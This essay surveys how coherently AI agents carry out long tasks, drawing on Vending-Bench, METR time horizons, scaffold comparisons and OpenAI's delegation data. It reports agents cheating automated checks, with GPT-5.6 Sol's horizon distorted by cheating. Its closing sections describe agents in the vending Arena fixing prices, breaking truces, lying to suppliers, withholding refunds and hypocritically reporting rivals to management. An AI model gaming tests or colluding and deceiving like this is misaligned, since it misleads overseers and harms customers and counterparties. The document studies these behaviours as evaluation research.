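- Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up and started to narrate its own despair as a story. In the story, the agent looked at an old email again and noticed its date. The model then worked out that the goods had arrived after its failed attempt to stock them, and it went back to selling.

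A derailed run can recover, as the Gemini case shows, but Backlund and Petersson found that this was rare. Once an agent had filled its recent history with alarmed emails, each new prompt contained little else, so self-conditioning may have led it to write more of them.

The environment also affected how active the agents were. In extra runs with GPT-4o mini, removing the daily fee did not increase sales. The agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day, as if it had no reason to act when waiting was free. With a daily fee of 5 dollars, all the runs ended before day 100.

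### Did the agents fail because they forgot?

Backlund and Petersson tested the effect of memory by giving GPT-4o mini a context window of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens and keeping everything else the same. The agents with more memory did worse. They also used the note-taking tools about as often as the agents with less memory, although they needed them less.

The other check compared the day each model's 30,000-token window filled up with the day it stopped making sales. Backlund and Petersson reasoned that if the growing length of the text caused the failures, sales should stop while the window was still filling. But Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full. The correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

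This correlation is weak evidence because it comes from nine model averages and depends heavily on one of them. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, it rises to about 0.81. That model's average and worst results are identical to the cent, which suggests that they come from a single run. Even the higher correlation does not prove that memory was to blame, because an agent that uses few messages per day will reach a later date before its context window fills, and also before anything else goes wrong.

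The check is also better suited to detecting whether models get confused as their input grows than whether they forget. The repair view of 2023 was mostly about forgetting. An agent with a sliding window starts to forget only once the window is full and each new message pushes out an old one. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, as they would if forgetting were the cause.

The recorded runs are more informative than the correlation. In the typical breakdown, the agent read the delivery date but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A longer context window or a better notebook would not have helped. Sonnet filled its notebook without reading it. So poor memory cannot explain the failures that Backlund and Petersson describe in most detail, although it may have contributed to the gradual decline of longer runs.

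These tests have limits. GPT-4o mini was a small model even then, and a stronger one might have made good use of 60,000 tokens. Five runs is a small sample when results vary this much. The human baseline is one person who played for five hours. That person thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however often they repeated the task, which may well be true, but nobody measured it.

### When more reasoning means less memory

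A finding from May 2026 makes memory a possible cause again. By then Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had released a second version, in which the agent runs the machine for a simulated year. When a run outgrows the context window, a scaffold can replace the earlier part with a summary, which developers call compaction. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned much less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Andon Labs was surprised enough to repeat the test at a lower reasoning effort, a setting that influences how much the model writes to itself before it acts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives the final balances.

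| Model | High effort (dollars) | Max effort (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 7,971 | 10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5,787 | 2,992 |

Opus 4.7 earned more at Max effort than at High, but Opus 4.8 earned about half as much at Max as it did at High. At Max, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens and went through more than twice as many compactions. Andon Labs suggests that the extra reasoning kept filling the context window, so the scaffold had to compact the run more often and the agent lost more of what it knew.

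Opus 4.8's notes fit this account. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". An agent might do this if it kept forgetting which notes it already had.

Andon Labs presents this only as a hypothesis, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compaction. Changing the effort level changes how long the model deliberates as well as how often it loses text to compaction, and long deliberation may itself do harm. An agent in trouble may also think more, so the bad results could be causing the extra reasoning. A better test would keep Opus 4.8 at Max effort and give it a larger context window, so that only the number of compactions falls.

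Anthropic instead attributes Opus 4.8's poor result to a change in training. It had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents, but left this training out for Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to dishonest behaviour. The new model was then easier to cheat and worse at getting good deals. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 and accepted prices about twice as high.

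The two explanations are compatible because they apply to different gaps. Opus 4.8 has the same training at both effort levels, so the missing business training can't by itself explain why it did worse at Max than at High. Compaction can't explain the whole difference between the models, because Opus 4.8 at High used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 at Max yet finished with little more than half the money. Both readings are tentative, since Anthropic reports one balance for each setting and no spread between runs.

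The finding also depends on the scaffold. Anthropic tells users of Opus 4.8 that higher effort uses more tokens but gives better results, and recommends a setting above the default for difficult tasks and long-running work. Vending-Bench 2 manages the context in its own way, with Anthropic's context-trimming tool switched off. With that tool or a larger context window, higher effort may also improve results on this benchmark.

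The result for Opus 4.8 may differ from the earlier test, in which GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory, because a strong model can use a long text that a weak model gets lost in. In the adding test described earlier, length alone did almost no harm to the largest models. If that holds for agents, short context was a poor explanation for the failures of weak models but has become a better one as models improved, because a model that can use its history does worse without it.

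### The same model in a different scaffold

In a rough comparison based on Huang and colleagues' machine-learning tests, changing the scaffold from AutoGPT to the researchers' own raised the success rate about twice as much as changing the model from GPT-4-turbo to Claude 3 Opus.

That ratio depends on which models and scaffolds one compares. GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus were close in ability, and comparing GPT-3.5 with a model from 2026 would make the choice of model look far more important. AutoGPT was also an unusually poor scaffold for these tasks, so other scaffolds had a lot of room to improve on it.

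*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a scaffold can overcome the limits of a single context window. In one task, the agent writes an algorithm to find the cheapest way to copy large datasets between cloud data centres within a time limit, and a simulator with 71 locations calculates the cost. The researchers compared five scaffolds, all using OpenAI's o3, and ran each one ten times with a limit of 100 evaluations per run.

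Two of the scaffolds, Glia and Engram, let the agent work like a researcher who forms a hypothesis, tests it and studies the result. Glia launches four separate agents and takes the best answer, but the agents share nothing, so each has to rediscover what the others know. Engram, which is the researchers' own design, runs its agents one after another:

1. An agent starts with an empty context window and reads a short digest of what earlier agents learned.
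2. It chooses an approach, writes code and runs experiments until it decides to stop.
3. It adds its best score, its main insights, its failures and its suggestions to the digest.
4. The scaffold stores all code and logs in an archive, where later agents can look up the details.

Engram found the cheapest solutions of the five. Its best solution in each run cost 662 dollars on average. Its best result across all tests was 622 dollars, compared with 626 for the best algorithm designed by people. In another task, distributing requests among servers that run a language model, Engram reduced the average response time to 23.9 seconds, compared with 25.7 for Glia.

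Engram discards more of the context window between agents than compaction does, yet this helped. Two features may explain why the result differed from the vending machine's. An Engram agent writes its summary after finishing a line of work, whereas a full window can force compaction partway through. Every new agent also has instructions to start by reviewing earlier work, so the notes don't go unread as Sonnet's did. A memory tool seems to help only if the scaffold or the model's training makes the agent use it.

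The model still mattered, even with a good scaffold. Karimi and colleagues found that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 discovered the best kinds of solution more reliably. Part of the strategy also came from the people who wrote the prompt. All of the scaffolds did best when it recommended treating the problem as an optimisation and then looking for approximations, though adding the complete mathematical formulation brought no measurable gain. Without that recommendation, the other scaffolds stayed with one familiar family of methods, but Engram still found better ones. Engram's simulator scored every attempt, so progress was easier to recognise than it would be for most businesses.

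Differences in set-up can even be larger than differences between generations of models. Toolathlon has 108 office, shopping and research tasks that take about 20 turns each. In Anthropic's own scaffold, Opus 4.6 completed 56.8% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 59.9%, a gain of 3.1 points over two generations. Opus 4.7 scored 59.3% in that scaffold but only 52.8% on the public leaderboard, a difference of 6.5 points. Anthropic attributes about 3 of those points to its use of frozen data. The leaderboard also used the model's default settings instead of maximum effort.

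Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that the harness is often what limits the length of task an agent can complete. But they also list working out how much credit the model and the harness each deserve as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems. There may be no general answer, since the two affect each other. For example, a harness that forces an agent to reread its notes helps a lot if the model would otherwise ignore them, but very little if the model would reread them anyway.

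### Did training on multi-step tasks make the difference?

Lee attributes the better agents of 2024 to a change in training. A language model's basic training is a form of imitation learning. Understanding AI illustrates the weakness of this method with an experiment by Stephane Ross, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University around 2009.

Ross recorded himself playing the racing game SuperTuxKart and trained a neural network to press the buttons he would have pressed. The network drove well for a few seconds, then drifted to the side and fell off the track. Ross was a good player who rarely left the middle of the road, so his recordings contained few examples of how to get back to it. After a small mistake, the network was in a situation the recordings rarely covered, so it made a larger mistake.

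The solution was to let the network drive while Ross pressed the buttons he thought were right. His corrections turned the network's mistakes into training examples that showed how to recover. After a few laps, the car stayed on the track.

Lee thinks AutoGPT and BabyAGI strayed from their tasks for a similar reason. GPT-4 had learned mostly from finished texts, which rarely show a writer making a mistake halfway through a long job, noticing it and correcting it. An agent trained to imitate such texts therefore gets little practice in fixing its own errors.

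People cannot correct every mistake a language model might make, so AI companies automated the feedback with reinforcement learning. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1 this way on mathematics and programming, the model learned to stop and reconsider earlier conclusions, although nobody had programmed it to. Lee also cites a 2025 study by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, in which models got worse at unfamiliar problems with more imitation training, whereas models trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well on them as on familiar ones.

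The timing fits, since AI companies moved more of their computing power into this later stage of training during 2024, just before reliable agents appeared. In early 2024, StackBlitz, which makes programming tools, tried to build a product that creates whole apps from a single prompt, but found the models too inaccurate. It succeeded with the models of mid-2024. This shows that the product needed a better model, but not that reinforcement learning made the model better.

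Vending-Bench also suggests that such training helps but does not eliminate incoherence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Lee names as one of the models that reinforcement learning made possible, earned the most money in the simulation but was also the model that wrote to the FBI.

A more direct test would train a small model on long runs and see whether it matches much larger ones. The Agents-A1 team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory did something close to this in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026). The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model on recorded runs of searching, coding and using tools, which averaged 45,000 tokens.

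In the first of three training stages, the model imitated recorded runs from all subject areas. The team then trained a specialist "teacher" for each area, using reinforcement learning for search, tool use and following instructions, and more imitation for science. In the last stage, the model made its own attempts and was trained towards the next words that the teacher for that area rated more likely. This stage resembles Ross's solution because the model receives guidance in situations that its own actions led to.

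According to the team, Agents-A1 beat two models with about a trillion parameters, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-pro, on five tests. This counts against the idea that only enormous models can do such work. But the five include a test of following precise instructions and Olympiad-style science questions, which do not require long series of actions. On BrowseComp, which requires persistent web searching for hard-to-find facts, the team claims only that its model is "highly competitive". The training also combined imitation, reinforcement learning and guidance from teachers, so the results can't show which of them produced the gains. The results support the general claim that training on long runs matters, but Lee's emphasis on reinforcement learning remains unproven.

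Anthropic removed a piece of training from Opus 4.8, which then ran a worse business than Opus 4.7 despite doing better on nearly all of Anthropic's other tests. General ability evidently did not make up for the missing training, though compaction may account for part of the decline. Anthropic surely changed other things between the two models, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment.

If practice is so important, agents may be most persistent in the kinds of work that are easiest to practise. Reinforcement learning needs a result that a program can check. The Agents-A1 team accepted a training task only if it had a clear answer that an automatic verifier could confirm. Set tasks fit that description, but an open-ended goal gives an agent much less to learn from. Chen and colleagues observe that a single success signal at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, which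 is why many researchers now try to score individual steps. For example, a vending business's balance after a year is one number that results from thousands of decisions, so it doesn't show which of them were mistakes.

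## How long can agents now keep working at a set task?

A program can check the result of a set task, which makes such tasks suitable for measurement as well as for training. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It gives each model a time horizon, stated as the time a skilled person would need for the same work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose to measure task length because agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. This was also the common complaint about AutoGPT.

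### How METR derives a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four hours, the task counts as two hours long.
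2. METR joins the model to a scaffold and runs the resulting agent six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and correct the scores.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

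One way to write the curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so p is 50% for any b.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

### From four minutes to a working week

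| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
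| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | – |

The first five values come from METR (2026), which recalculated the horizons in January on a larger set of 228 tasks. In March METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%, so the values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat too high. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published two days after the correction.

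On 20 November 2026, METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. GPT-6 Astra is not the newest model, since by the end of November *AI #196* (thezvi, 2026) was already discussing its successor, Astra 6.2, and Google's Gemini Neon.

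The measured growth rate depends on the starting date. In METR's January figures, the horizon doubled about every seven months counting from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) for the November update. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached the upper end of her range weeks before the end of the year, though on a different set of tasks.

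### Why the horizon is not a number of unattended hours

The horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes humans. METR says a 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work unsupervised for 16 hours. When agents succeed, they usually take a fraction of the human time, partly because they look up less and often write a whole program in one go.

An agent can also run for far longer than its horizon. Anyone willing to pay could have kept BabyAGI's endless loop running for a month on a model whose horizon was a few minutes.

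The horizon is more informative about coherence. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, since many people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new fault that you can understand only if you remember what has already failed. To complete such a task, an agent must make its later actions fit its earlier ones, or at least repair the damage when they don't.

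METR also times people who are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the project would often be faster, so a two-hour horizon does not cover everything that an experienced employee does in two hours.

### How firm are the longest values?

In January METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths were estimates. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November update are estimates too. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. At that point, small changes in a few results move the curve a long way. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had in May.

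*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human completion times. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate is much more certain than any single horizon. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the results.

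Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each of METR's tasks is for a model. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with length. A model that can do the 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing the 30-minute ones, but another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, is much harder. GPT-4 started near the short end of the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the early doublings required less improvement than the later ones.

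Cheating, where an agent passes the automatic check without doing the task, can distort a value far more than any of this. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours under the strictest scoring of such runs and more than 270 hours under the most lenient. METR did not regard the result as robust.

The scaffold made less difference here than in the comparison with AutoGPT. When METR moved its tests to new software, o3's time horizon on the old tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes, but on the larger set of tasks the old and new software gave almost the same result. Both scaffolds were competent, so a poor one could still hurt performance.

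### Reliability and the half-life model

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the excitement over Claude Mythos Preview because a 50% success rate is no use to someone who needs the work done. He points out that a model can exhaust METR's tasks at the 50% level and still have plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

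Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has proposed a model that would fill this gap. It assumes that an agent runs the same risk of fatal failure in every minute of a task, where task length is the time a human would need. The agent's chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, which Ord calls the half-life, as in radioactive decay. The chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where the half-life h equals the 50% horizon. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps.

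Under the model, the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth as long. Two of the measured pairs below come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which quotes figures from METR's older set of tasks. The 80% value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, predicted by half-life |
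|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at least 5 hours |

All three AI models have a shorter 80% horizon than the half-life model predicts. They fail more often than it predicts on short tasks and succeed more often on long ones. For GPT-5, the two measured horizons imply that b in METR's curve is about 0.8. With that value, the curve predicts success in about 24% of attempts at a nine-hour task, while the half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts 6%.

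OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides another check, using internal records to estimate how often agents completed the company's researchers' tasks without help. If the failure rate is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

| Month (2026) | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks, measured | Success on 4–8 hour tasks, predicted by half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
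| March | 23% | 13% | 5% |
| October | 46% | 35% | 21% |

The agents again did better on the longer tasks than the half-life model predicts. This evidence is rougher than METR's because the researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and the long tasks they gave agents may have been of a different kind from the short ones.

A likely explanation is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for a model. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success in every run, it would succeed in all six runs on only one task in 64 and fail in all six on another one in 64. Some tasks evidently suit the model, and others contain something it cannot do.

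Ord's idea could still hold in a weaker form, with a separate half-life for each task. Averaging over many tasks with different half-lives gives a curve that drops quickly at first and then flattens, as the measured curves do. But then nobody could predict success on a new task from its length alone. The flat stretch that Fithian found is also hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate, because a 30-minute task gives an agent ten times as long to fail as a 3-minute task.

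The choice of curve matters most to users who need high reliability. For GPT-5, the half-life model implies a 99% horizon of two minutes, while METR's curve, extended that far, implies about 30 seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that a person should still check the work of an agent whose 50% horizon is two hours.

### Long projects and the people behind them

People have used agents for projects far longer than METR's tasks. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, used agents to port it to the programming language Rust in 11 days. Having created Bun, he was unusually well placed to direct the work and judge the result. A port is also close to an ideal set task, because the old program defines what the new one has to do. The whole project took 11 days, but no agent necessarily worked alone for that long.

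Thezvi also mentions Eli Tyre, who built software over two months with 70 hours of his own screen time. At his request, Anthropic's model Fable estimated that this would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours and $500,000. That would be 100 hours of work for each hour of supervision, but the estimate is the model's own, and the total may cover several separate programs.

The other case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which thezvi credits to Claude and Levent Alpoge. The proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to reduce it to 76,000 lines. A proof of that length is strong evidence of coherence, since Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. But Lean doesn't check whether a step is needed, and 99.6% of the lines in the first version turned out to be unnecessary.

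Such showpieces are weak evidence of how often agents succeed. OpenAI's records are better evidence because they cover everyday work. In September 2026 the company reported that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. In its November update, it reported that the agents completed 35% of tasks of this length on their own. The first figure is a share of successful tasks and the second is a share of all tasks, so they can't be compared directly. According to Naam, OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports.

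The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to fix.

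At OpenAI, agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. This total combines the time of agents running in parallel, and by mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four at once. It reflects the agents' persistence and OpenAI's willingness to pay for it, but does not measure how much of the work was useful.

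Naam, an author and investor, uses the same data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 41 times as long as his Google estimate and 33 times as long as his OpenAI estimate.

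Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may do a task up to ten times as fast as the people METR times. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could then count as more than two and a half hours on METR's scale. That would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. METR's original paper on time horizons reported that agents did worse on messier tasks. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when their results were judged as a whole instead of scored by a program.

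### What a passed test leaves open

On set tasks, agents have become far more coherent since 2023. GPT-4 managed half of the tasks that take a person three or four minutes. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is a working week, and even a tenth of that would be about 70 times as long as GPT-4's. An agent could not do work of this length if it forgot its purpose every few steps, as agents did in many AutoGPT runs. The evidence now indicates that language models can carry some long tasks through to the end.

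Some of this coherence comes from having a test, though. The agent can use the test to see whether something is still wrong and when to stop, because the task's designer has already decided what counts as a good result. An agent told to "increase net worth" has to decide for itself whether a plan is working and when to give it up.

Tests can also reward the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that many reported successes on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults for models to repair, were due to weak tests or to answers in the training data. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, its actions may well have been coherent, but they were aimed at passing the check rather than doing the task.

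METR's November update included a few tasks without an automatic check. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR's research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal notes some progress: METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it. There were too few of these tasks to establish a trend.

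In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The specialists who worked on GPT-6 Astra and its successor at OpenAI also said most of the key ideas came from people, although one said an agent had suggested important ideas.

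## What do agents do when told only to make money for a year?

The simulated vending machine business gives an agent a goal much like Entrepreneur-GPT's. Andon Labs released the second version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in November 2025. The agent starts with 500 dollars and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Apart from the time limit, the goal is open-ended, because the agent isn't given steps to follow or a target amount.

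### A year with one machine

The prompt casts the model as Charles Paxton, an autonomous agent who manages an outdoor machine in San Francisco for a company called Vendings and Stuff. It says that the company will not help and that the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after a year. In effect, the agent is told to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance.

The daily work and the $2 fee are the same as in the first version of the benchmark, but a full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the prompt also prices the agent's output at $100 per million tokens, and the scaffold trims the run's history when it exceeds 69,000 tokens.

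The main change is that other people in the simulation now cause trouble. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or switch to a worse deal after the agent has agreed to a good one, and even the honest ones try to get the most out of their customers. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 struggled because it trusted its suppliers too much. It paid one supplier before it had an order specification, and that supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 and energy drinks for $6.

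Andon Labs also added better tools for notes and reminders, and changed the scoring so that unsold stock no longer counts. An agent that keeps reordering by the same rule until the last day will be left with stock that adds nothing to its score, so agents have to plan for the end of the year.

### How much the agents earn

The best average balance has almost tripled since the benchmark came out. The last column of the table compares each record with $63,000, Andon Labs' estimate of what a good strategy could earn.

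| Model | Period | Average final balance (dollars) | Share of 63,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 8,018 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 10,937 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 11,182 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 15,515 | 25% |

All of these results come from solo runs, in which the agent has no competitors. The 11,182 dollars for Opus 5 is from Andon Labs' solo leaderboard, and the Japanese site TechFeed separates it from the competitive version, in which Opus 5 finished with about 7,000 dollars. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) mistakenly presents the 11,182 dollars as the result of a competition.

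Later models have not all done better. Andon Labs' post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) reports average balances of 14,428 dollars for GPT-6 Sol, 10,537 for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 finished with less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 had finished with only 5,422.

The figure of 63,000 dollars is an estimate of what a strategy could earn, not the score of a person who played the year. An agent would need an average profit of about 171 dollars a day to reach it, and GPT-6 Astra made about 41. *Vending-Bench 2*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, treats the estimate as the level of a skilled human and concludes that even the best models capture only a small fraction of it. That may be right, but the people who made the estimate also designed the simulation, and a newcomer might earn much less. The one person who played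 the first version earned less than the best model did on average.

Andon Labs has fitted a straight line to the record scores, and the line rises by 822 dollars a month. If this trend continued, an agent would reach 63,000 dollars in nearly five years. The trend may not hold, and a model that found a much better strategy could score well above the line.

The top models on the leaderboard used their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. They also all bought their goods cheaply, either by bargaining hard or by finding better suppliers. Much of the interesting behaviour, and most of the dishonesty, came from this search for cheap goods.

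### Agents that compete

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored on its own balance. Andon Labs notes that customers almost always pick the cheapest option. Each agent knows that its rivals are AI systems but not which models they are, because they go by human names. An agent can also report a rival to management, but every complaint gets the same automatic reply and management never intervenes.

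| Arena round | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 7,400 dollars | Claude Opus 5, about 7,000 | Kimi K3, about 3,200 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, 10,530 dollars | Claude Opus 5.5, 8,094 | Grok 4.7, 7,930 |

Balances from different rounds aren't comparable, because each agent's income depends on its opponents.

The business magazine Inc. Russia describes an exchange from the July round. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed to the other agents that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. The bottles cost $1.50 wholesale, so everyone would make a profit. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 also cut its price to $2.14. Sol then complained to the management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

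A made-up example shows why the cut was tempting. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day and the three machines share them equally at 2.15 dollars. Each agent makes 65 cents a bottle on 30 bottles, or 19.50 dollars. If one agent charges 2.14 dollars and gets every customer, it makes 64 cents a bottle on 90 bottles, or 57.60 dollars. The agreement makes this possible by keeping the other two at 2.15 dollars. But the advantage lasts only until they respond, and if the agents keep undercutting each other, all three will soon earn less than under the agreement.

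Sol may have proposed the agreement in order to break it, or it may have meant to keep it and then noticed how much it could gain by cutting its price by one cent. The evidence of planning is clearer for Opus 5. According to Inc. Russia, it negotiated minimum prices while already planning to undercut them on the most profitable products.

### How often they colluded, cheated and withheld refunds

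Andon Labs has counted some of these acts. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers the first Fable model, and the figures for the July models come from press reports on the company's findings.

| Conduct | Count |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel | 6 of 6 Arena games |
| Opus 5.5 took part in a cartel | 0 of 4 Arena games |
| Fable 5 formed cartels in other business simulations | 9 of 12 runs |
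| Opus 4.8 formed cartels in the same simulations | 4 of 12 runs |
| Truces broken by Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | 11, 2 and 1 |
| Refunds paid by Opus 5 over six Arena games | 8.54 dollars |
| Refunds paid by GPT-5.6 Sol | 655 dollars |

Fable 5's rate of 9 in 12 comes from Andon Labs' internal simulations, not Vending-Bench. In its five Arena games, Fable 5 was the only agent that initiated price-fixing, while Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs considered five games too few, so it added 24 runs in the internal simulations. The gap between 9 and 4 in those runs could still be due to chance, since a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

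Fable 5 also wrote about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, so it had more opportunities to collude. Each of its emails was also more than twice as likely to be used for coordination, so the number of emails explains only part of the difference.

Such habits can change quickly. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas its predecessor had colluded in every game. But Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

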